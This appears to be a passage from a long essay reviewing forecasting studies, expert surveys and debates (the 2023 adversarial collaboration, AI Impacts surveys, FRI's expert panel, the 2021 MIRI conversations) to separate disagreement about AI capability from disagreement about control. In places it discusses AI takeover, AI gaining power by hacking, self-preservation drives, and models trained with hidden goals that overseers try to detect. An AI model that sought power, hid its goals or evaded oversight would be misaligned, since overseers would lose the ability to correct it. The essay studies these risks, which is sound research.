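Forecasters in the study estimated only how each event would change the total risk, so their numbers can't separate these effects. Anyone repeating the study should ask for two numbers after each event: the chance that capable AI will exist, and the chance of catastrophe if it does. In the example above, they would show that the two people disagree only about how reassuring the growth is.

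### A disagreement beneath both beliefs?

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that much of the dispute was about worldview rather than AI. The differences they describe fall roughly into three areas.

The groups had different expectations about how fast the world changes. The skeptics started from the observation that change is usually slow and new technology takes a long time to spread. They thought sudden human extinction would be extraordinary, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, so this group thought it would be extraordinary for people to survive alongside something much smarter.

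The forecasters also differed over how far to trust an argument with several steps. Blake, a skeptic, said that theories usually fail when they meet reality, and compared AI catastrophe scenarios to fears about the Y2K bug. Wesley, who was concerned, thought the basic argument was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

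Teshi, another concerned participant, noticed that the two groups' reasoning matched the two forms the imaginary forecaster Eve filled in. The skeptics listed what would have to go wrong, and the concerned group listed what would have to go right. Teshi called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning.

Finally, the groups differed over whose change of mind counts. Each group's best question was about whether people like themselves would become more or less worried, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimates. One of them, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". As a result, this question had the worst value of discrimination in the study and would be expected to widen the median pair's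 disagreement by about 10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to have seen a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than to have just followed their friends. But a question about such a change of mind is not much use for locating a disagreement, because it doesn't show what the evidence was or whether it concerned capability or control.

Worldview can affect someone's total only by changing their estimate of capability, of control, or of how bad a loss of control would be, so it isn't a third number to multiply by the other two. It resembles "fast progress" in the Bayesian network. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly will tend to expect capable AI later and society to have more time to respond. Apparently separate disagreements about capability and control could therefore both come from this one difference in worldview.

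Judging by the medians, the skeptics' general caution seems to have affected some of their forecasts more than others. They expected powerful AI by 2100 about as confidently as the concerned group did, but they had doubts about later steps, such as how soon AI would far surpass humans and whether it would develop dangerous goals. Those steps also had the least direct evidence in 2023. This pattern fits the theory that the groups differed in how much they trusted long arguments, but it also fits the simpler theory that they just disagreed about those steps.

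The 2022 tournament offers a better test because it covered other dangers. The experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters did for every risk, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. So the two groups seem to disagree about more than AI. But the gap was much larger for AI, which a difference in general outlook can't fully explain.

The organizers inferred these differences in worldview from what people wrote and said rather than measuring them, and they describe a detailed analysis as beyond the project's scope. They suggest checking whether people who distrust multi-step arguments about AI also distrust them on other subjects, and whether that distrust makes them more accurate forecasters. Two people can try a small version of this by forecasting an unrelated question, such as the chance of a nuclear war this century, and comparing their reasons.

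### Objections to the study

With 11 people in each group, a couple of unusual answers can shift a median. The organizers kept the study small so that participants could engage deeply, and they acknowledge that most of the cruxes aren't clearly better than one another. They also found that people disagreed widely within each group, so they may have been measuring many sets of views instead of two. The evidence for the question about evaluators is stronger than for most. In one of its two versions, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only seven.

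The funder's role in recruiting the concerned group is a fair worry. Open Philanthropy funds work to reduce AI risk, and its staff recommended or approved the experts. The organizers present this as a strength, because critics of the tournament had complained that it lacked people who could make a compelling case for concern. This was a sensible way to find good advocates, but it makes the group's 20% estimate weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe, and the group's favorite cruxes may reflect the views of one intellectual community.

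It is harder to interpret the fact that the skeptics spent more hours on the project than the concerned group. The organizers reply that participants could choose their hours within a suggested range, and that the skeptics had extra reading and chose to put more time into their forecasts. They also speculate that the skeptics were more conscientious, since they met more deadlines and answered more emails. The concerned group moved further in percentage points despite spending less time, so hours of engagement don't predict who changed their mind. But the concerned group may have studied the skeptics' case less than the skeptics studied theirs.

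The complaint on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post, that the definition of catastrophe left out takeovers most people survive, also applies here. The narrow definition could have made the two groups look further apart on control than they are, though they also disagreed widely about the chance of 60% of humanity dying.

The forecasts themselves also had problems. The organizers dropped 13 logically incoherent answers, about 2% of the total. Nobody knows whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts of this kind, and most evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

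### Do adversarial collaborations change minds elsewhere?

The lack of persuasion wouldn't have surprised Kahneman, who invented the method. He opened *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, with the line "People don't change their minds."

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% of respondents said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One participant said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Often, each theory turned out to hold under different conditions.

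Nobody reported that the results had favored the other side more than their own. Five people complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues suggest that this may reflect motivated reasoning, or that scientists whose theories did well were more likely to reply.

Of the 29 people who replied, 27 said they would do another adversarial collaboration, though nine of those had reservations. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because everyone in it had finished a project or was close to finishing one. People with the worst experiences may never have published anything that would have let the researchers find them. The researchers also have an interest in the result. Tetlock, who also worked on the AI study, runs the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania with Clark, according to Penn Today's *In the pursuit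 of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*.

The 34% measures something different from the AI study's result, in which 11 of the 22 participants moved at least slightly toward the other side. The scientists described changes of belief in their own words, while the forecasters could count as having moved by changing a number slightly after reading the news. The scientists' projects also ended with new data from an experiment or analysis that both sides had helped design, whereas the forecasters had to stop before any of their questions had been answered.

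Theories about different things are hard to test fairly against each other, even by experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in an adversarial collaboration on consciousness. To get a prediction from every theory, researchers may have to settle for an experiment that is peripheral to what the theories are about. Some theories then need extra assumptions to predict anything, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction and little reason to give up the theory if the prediction fails.

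In the AI study, the skeptics cared most about lethal technology and the concerned group about alignment. The best question the two groups could find was about what evaluators would report. James, a skeptic, argued that even a positive finding might not lead to disaster, because the AI might barely have the abilities in question, it might never use them to hurt anyone, and the discovery would probably prompt people to work harder on safeguards.

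## Surveys that ask about both beliefs

The adversarial collaboration involved only 22 people. Surveys can reach thousands, but most ask only for a date or a risk estimate, which isn't enough to tell whether people disagree about capability or control.

### What a survey has to ask

A survey that separates the two beliefs needs both questions from the earlier checklist, a dated capability forecast and a risk conditional on it. It also needs the same people to answer both, which is easy to overlook. Take two invented surveys. In each, half the respondents give capable AI a 90% chance and half give it 10%, while half put the conditional risk at 40% and half at 2%. The only difference is who gives which pair of answers:

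| | First half of respondents | Second half of respondents | Ratio of total risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 90% × 40% = 36% | 10% × 2% = 0.2% | 180 |
| Survey B | 90% × 2% = 1.8% | 10% × 40% = 4% | 2.2 |

Both surveys have the same average answer to each question, so a report that gave only those averages would not show that people in survey A disagree widely about the total, while people in survey B hardly disagree about it.

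Many surveys don't measure beliefs about AI capability clearly. Tech Brew (2025) describes one in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that their field will inevitably produce AGI and 24% disagreed. The question gave no date, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to separating the two disagreements because it covers both timing and loss of control. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and a sizable minority feared that AI would escape human control. Those headline results don't show whether the people who expect AGI soonest are also the ones who fear losing control of it.

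### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. The adversarial collaboration later drew its skeptics from this tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

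For extinction caused by AI, the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters depended heavily on the deadline:

| Extinction from AI by | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The ratio should shrink for later dates if part of the disagreement is about timing. A superforecaster who expects dangerous AI around 2080 and an expert who expects it around 2040 will disagree widely about the risk for 2050 but less about the risk for 2100. The figure of 200 for 2030 deserves less weight, because few people can reliably tell a risk of one in a million from one in 100,000.

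These extinction forecasts weren't conditional on capable AI, so the tournament doesn't fully pass the test. But another of its questions gives a rough upper bound on how much of the gap in extinction forecasts comes from disagreement about capability. The superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare AGI to exist by 2050 at about 20%. If the AI experts had been certain of it, the two groups would differ by a factor of 5 on capability, compared with a 37-fold difference in extinction risk by 2050. On a log scale, that is 45% of the gap. The experts weren't certain, so capability's share must be lower, at least if extinction requires AGI and the medians are a fair guide to individuals.

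The superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 differed 8-fold, which is small compared with the spread within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and most of the AI experts' estimates ranged from around one in a thousand to near certainty.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The format of a question can affect the answers more than who is answering. When the organizers asked members of the public for the total risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they showed people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million.

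### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys that ask AI researchers about both capability and risk, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the numbers here are from the 2023 survey.

The series nearly passes the test. Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people), will exist. In a separate question, they are asked to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", in the wording reproduced by Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The phrase "at some point" is a weakness because respondents who expect HLMI in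 2035 imagine a very different world from those who expect it in 2200.

Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

Respondents also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", none of which told them to assume HLMI:

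| Cause named in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second version is narrower than the first, since losing control is only one way for AI advances to end in disaster. Its answer should therefore have been lower, but it was twice as high. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people saw each version. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture. Since a few words of phrasing doubled the answer, it is risky to read much into small differences between surveys.

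The answers are also skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% for the first version, which is more than three times the median. A minority of very worried researchers raises the mean.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

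To separate the two beliefs, though, a survey needs that assumption. The harm comes later, if a journalist reports the conditional number as the researcher's overall estimate. The famous 5% also came from questions without the assumption, so it isn't quite an example of this mistake. The medians match with and without the assumption, which suggests that most respondents either more or less take HLMI's eventual arrival for granted or don't pay much attention to the condition.

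Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the survey and regretted it, objects that the questions don't specify what the AI can do, when it arrives or how it would cause extinction. This complaint is harder to answer. Without those details, two people who both answer 5% may hold very different beliefs about AI.

The framing may also make extinction seem more central to researchers' thinking than it is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on researchers who described their concerns in their own words. The most common were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%), and most respondents weren't preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. This is compatible with the 5% figure, because an open question measures what comes to mind first, and a person can see a 5% chance of extinction while worrying mostly about fraud.

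Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, so worried researchers could be overrepresented. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to respond, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Even if the 5% who quit partway were the least worried, the median answer would still be 5%.

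That last calculation covers people who quit partway, but the 85% who never started are a larger worry. The best evidence against bias from their absence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk. This is convincing evidence against that kind of bias, but it doesn't rule out others. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation, suspects that junior people with less email are more likely to reply. She also points out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

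When organizers asked a self-selected audience at Harvard a version of the first extinction question, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. If AI Impacts' sample had resembled that audience, its median would have been far above 5%.

### Do people with shorter timelines see more risk?

If capability drove most of the disagreement, people who expect capable AI sooner should report much higher risks. The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys offer a simple check. Between them, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for automating every occupation moved 48 years closer. Yet the median risk estimate stayed the same for every question asked in both years.

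The check is imperfect. Most of the risk questions have no deadline, so expecting AI sooner needn't change a respondent's answer. People also favor round numbers, so the median could stay at 5% even if their actual estimates rose from 4% to 6%. AI Impacts had also expanded its pool from two publication venues to six. But if researchers thought that losing 13 years of preparation made AI much more dangerous, their answers should have shown some sign of it.

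Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did and also gave higher median risk estimates, which hints at a link between the two beliefs. But the groups differ in many ways, so the difference in risk estimates may have nothing to do with the expected dates.

Direct evidence about individuals comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of people who work on reducing existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. They also gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median year was 2033, and the median probability was 25%.

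People who gave earlier dates tended to report higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates can account for about 6% of the variation in risk (the correlation squared). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero.

The ranges say more than the correlation. Every attendee's 50% date fell between 2027 and 2045, so all of them gave AGI at least an even chance of existing well before 2100. Their capability beliefs for 2100 can therefore differ by at most a factor of 2 (50% against 100%). Their risk estimates ran from 5% to 95%, a factor of 19. On the log scale, capability explains at most 24% of the gap between the most and least worried attendees, leaving at least 76% for what happens once AGI exists. (This assumes that the risk comes from AGI. The question allowed any cause.)

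But the summit attracted people who already took the danger seriously. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 rarely works on preventing an AI catastrophe, and the absence of such people makes capability look less important than it would be in a broader group. Attendees' dates still seemed to affect their priorities. Those whose median date was 2032 or earlier leaned toward putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned toward putting in fewer.

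### Field's two clusters

Field surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with nine common claims. Field then linked pairs of claims whose answers had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25, and the links formed two groups of beliefs.

In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who thought advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

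The method groups opinions rather than people, so a respondent can hold opinions from both clusters. Nearly all the claims in the clusters are about control and danger. The network includes "timelines", but this means when respondents *want* AGI to be built, which is closer to a policy preference than a forecast. The survey has no dates or probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate either belief's share.

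It does contain one claim about capability that sharply divided the professions, whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI:

| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Academics | Safety researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 3.57 | 1.17 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 2.57 | 0.52 |
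| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.71 | 0.36 |

Academics and safety researchers differed least on the two statements closest to the "tool" and "agent" labels. They disagreed more about whether current methods lead to AGI than about whether AGI would have goals. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the labels describe the two professions.

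Field also found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. (Field writes at one point that only 21% had heard of it, which is wrong, because another 16% knew a little and the 63% counted as unfamiliar include people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.) Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

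Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about alignment. And the safety researchers, who were both the most familiar and the most concerned, could alone produce much of the correlation.

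Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but about half agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what the term means.

Field ran an experiment that could have distinguished causation from correlation. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced technology, including one on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the data couldn't show that the reading had an effect. Reading for under five minutes is a weak treatment, and only 87 people continued past the passage, so the result can't rule out a modest effect.

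Results from people with longer exposure to the topic also suggest that unfamiliarity explains little of the low concern it tends to accompany. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were still skeptics after two months. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of researchers who hadn't.

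### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a fixed panel since June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attempted to map the full range of opinion among experts and the public. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

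An early result was that experts' forecasts differed little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Individuals disagreed widely, but economists as a group weren't noticeably more skeptical about AI progress than people in the industry.

**A mistake about probabilities.** The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The original report listed the average expert's probability as 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Critics noticed that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

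A predicted share of the vote is different from a probability of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be 90% likely to win. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 24% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the rest will choose "moderate". Another sees an 80% chance that 10% will choose "rapid" and a 20% chance that 80% will. Both should answer 24%, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%. But the first gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 20% chance.

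Critics also pointed out that a scenario can be the "best match" without actually happening, because a world with even less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake matters here because calculating total risk from the risk in each scenario requires the probability of each scenario, which can't be derived from vote shares.

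**Risk under different speeds of progress.** The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked for risks in specified scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians for the experts:

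| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The speed of progress matters much more for catastrophe than for cybercrime. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is partly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. So the fivefold increase includes both the direct effect of capability and the effect of capability on control.

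These figures set an upper limit on how much disagreement about progress by 2030 can explain. Suppose two experts both accept the medians for 2100, but one is certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. Their totals would be 2% and 10%, which differ by a factor of 5. On a log scale, that would be 78% of the 8-fold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and 31% of the 167-fold gap in the adversarial collaboration.

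Real disagreements about progress are much smaller. In 2025, METR reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If we use those figures as rough stand-ins for the chance of the rapid scenario and treat everything else as slow, the totals are 3.6% and 2.64%. They differ by a factor of less than 1.4, which would account for about 15% of the gap in the tournament and 6% of the gap in the adversarial collaboration.

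That is a rough estimate, and it could be too low. The earlier studies asked about extinction and existential catastrophe, which may depend more on AI's power than the death of 10% of humanity does. More importantly, progress that is slow until 2030 could speed up later, so the 2% includes worlds in which very capable AI arrives in 2045. Someone who doubts it will arrive this century could give a figure well below 2% without being any more optimistic about control.

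The experts' written reasons suggest that the rest of their disagreement is about how society would respond. They differed over whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, with some expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A more direct measurement would compare the spread of answers *within* the rapid scenario, where everyone has to assume the same AI. In the previous wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same panel said when it expects AGI. Matching each person's answers across the two waves would provide all the data the test requires.

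On less extreme harm, the groups' forecasts compare differently than they did in 2022. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So superforecasters think AI will probably do serious damage and that governments are as likely as not to step in by 2030, which fits the skeptics' view in the adversarial collaboration that society will respond once harm begins.

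### A panel that varied the response to AI

The ninth wave varied the AI but didn't specify how the world would respond. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did nearly the reverse. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds. They estimated 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years, both under business as usual and in a world where governments and organizations take practical, cost-effective precautions.

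| Chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Precautions cut these risks by roughly 40–60%. The two studies aren't comparable, so setting this reduction against the fivefold effect of rapid progress doesn't show that capability matters more than the response to it. "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms, which is why its numbers are so much higher. Saeri and colleagues also described the precautions only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask how capable AI would be by 2030, so two experts with the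 same view of precautions could still give different answers because they expected different levels of capability.

After three rounds, the experts largely agreed on who is exposed to the risks (AI users and the public) and who should deal with them (the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators). Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By that standard, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". Part of the difference comes from the scale itself, because a median of 5 requires about half the panel to choose 5.

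After three rounds of reading each other's reasons, the experts agreed about who should act but very little about which risks should come first. Each expert picked three of the 24 risks as their top concerns, so if they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice at 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%.

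## Finding the disagreement in conversations and published arguments

People can find out whether they disagree about AI capability or control by talking it through, and an observer can often tell from their public statements. Both methods take less work than a survey or a forecasting project, but they rarely produce probabilities, so they are better at showing what a disagreement is about than how much of it comes from capability and how much from control.

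### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called double crux:

1. Two people state their disagreement precisely enough to tell what would count as evidence.
2. Each lists the beliefs behind their conclusion and asks of each one, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my mind?" If so, the belief is a crux.
3. They look for a double crux, which is a statement that one of them accepts, the other rejects, and both consider decisive.
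4. If they can't check it directly, they look for something observable that would be evidence about it.
5. They repeat the process with the double crux as the new disagreement.

Suppose Jade puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 16% and Kurt puts it at 2%. Jade first guesses that they disagree about how fast AI is improving. But Kurt already sees a 90% chance that AI will beat people at nearly all cognitive work by 2050, so even evidence that made him certain of it would barely change his 2%.

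Kurt suggests that people will never put AI in charge of anything important. Jade wouldn't change her mind even if she believed this, because an AI could gain power by hacking. When she asks why hacking doesn't worry him, Kurt says that developers would notice an AI with the wrong goals long before it could do serious harm. Jade says that if she believed that, she would have little left to worry about. Kurt admits that if it were false, he would be as worried as she is. They have found a double crux, so they put numbers on it:

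| | Chance developers notice in time | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade | 40% | 1% | 26% | 16% |
| Kurt | 96% | 1% | 26% | 2% |

They differ only in the first column, so the whole gap comes from one belief about oversight, which is part of the control belief. They could check the oversight belief by looking for experiments in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to find it. Kurt should say in advance how many failures by the second team would lower his confidence.

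Real disagreements seldom have one neat crux that both sides share. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the questions that mattered most to each side hardly overlapped. But if two people look for a shared crux and find that one person's only crux is about capability and the other's is about control, they at least learn why their arguments haven't moved each other.

The hardest part is knowing what would change your own mind. In *Double Crux*, Sabien calls the technique tentative and notes that CFAR's handbook has no write-up of the class on finding cruxes that students are supposed to take first. Some of the technique's benefit may come just from giving people a goal other than winning.

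### The 2021 conversations

In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, held a series of online conversations about AI risk and published the logs almost unedited. Yudkowsky, who works there, debated several researchers who were less pessimistic, including Richard Ngo, Christiano and Rohin Shah. These were the main exchanges:

| Conversation | Main dispute | Belief |
|---|---|---|
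| Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | Can AI do world-changing research without becoming dangerous? | Control |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on capability gains | Does Yudkowsky's general theory of intelligence make useful predictions about AI? | Both |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff | Will AI's power grow gradually or suddenly? | Capability |
| Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | Why might an AI's skills carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does? | Control |

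The first conversation, on alignment difficulty, began with "pivotal acts", actions that would prevent any later AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, the first developers of AGI would have three months to two years before too many others could build it, and that in that time they would need to get their AI to do something drastic without killing everyone. Ngo proposed having the AI solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this was an especially dangerous job because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Ngo said this seemed like a crux for him.

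Ngo thought AI could come to understand the world much better than people do while being far less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. Evolution made humans good at seeking power, but developers can train AI on math and science instead. GPT-3, then a leading language model, could already do some reasoning and showed few signs of having goals.

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of the time on Yudkowsky's reply. He argued that nobody can train an AI to be very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly identical. At best, the AI could learn to refuse to drive blue cars. Yudkowsky thinks the skills needed for research and for taking over the world are similarly close, because both involve searching through possible actions for ones that lead to a particular result. He also thinks a powerful enough search is dangerous whatever its purpose.

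Ngo tried to separate the question of capability from the question of control by imagining an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but argued that it would become dangerous, without any change to its internal workings, if someone described the real world to it as its next hypothetical.

This is why disagreement about capability kept getting mixed up with disagreement about control. If Yudkowsky is right, the reasoning that makes a system capable also makes it hard to control, so it makes little sense to forecast one without the other. In a Bayesian network, the capability and control nodes would share a parent node for how much the skills needed for useful work overlap with those needed to seize power. Ngo's optimism depended on AI becoming better than people at research while still being safe to use.

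A question that fixes the level of capability would separate Yudkowsky's and Ngo's views: if an AI does alignment research better than any human, how likely is it to also seek power? They never gave probabilities, but they narrowed the disagreement. Yudkowsky thought an AI trained only on subjects like math would probably be safe at the level of a "village idiot" and was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also accepted that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous. He would have switched to research on such an AI at once if a proof could save the world, but he couldn't think of one that would. In a later write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo pointed out that AI had solved problems such as chess with much less generality than people had expected.

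Ngo and Yudkowsky said less about society's response. Ngo suggested that AI might help the US and China monitor AI projects, or produce evidence of danger that would persuade leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky thought that monitoring was politically unrealistic and that persuading leaders would require superhuman manipulation. Ngo suspected that geopolitics was part of their disagreement but felt better qualified to discuss how minds work, so they moved on. The space a topic gets in a log is therefore a poor guide to how much of the disagreement it explains.

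**Capability gains.** In the next conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's complaint that Yudkowsky had twice relied too heavily on the same powerful abstraction, first when predicting that AI would rapidly improve itself and then when arguing that capable AI would pursue goals. Ngo thought the real world would be messier and leave more time to learn. If Ngo was right, the same error made Yudkowsky expect both faster progress and less control.

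Yudkowsky had already conceded that AI's abilities had grown a great deal without self-improvement, which had surprised him. When he and Ngo later returned to GPT-3, he accepted it as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

**Takeoff.** Christiano argued that the basic technology for AGI already existed and that adding computing power over the coming decades would gradually and predictably increase its impact. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI or could say when it would come. He expected that once someone worked out how, AGI would quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

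People can disagree about capability in ways that a dated forecast might not reveal. Two people could both think there is an 80% chance that capable AI will exist by 2100 and still disagree about whether it will arrive suddenly. Whether it arrives suddenly also matters for control, as with the sudden jumps in the 2019 map of hypotheses.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) ended the series with a discussion of why an AI that becomes competent in a new situation might not also stay well behaved there, which is a question about control.

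Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any one of his replies as his main idea. He said he had a single view of intelligence and argued for whichever part the other person rejected. So in 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how AI's capabilities would grow, and by 2021 he was explaining why alignment is hard. Someone who read only the earlier or only the later arguments might mistake their subject for his main concern.

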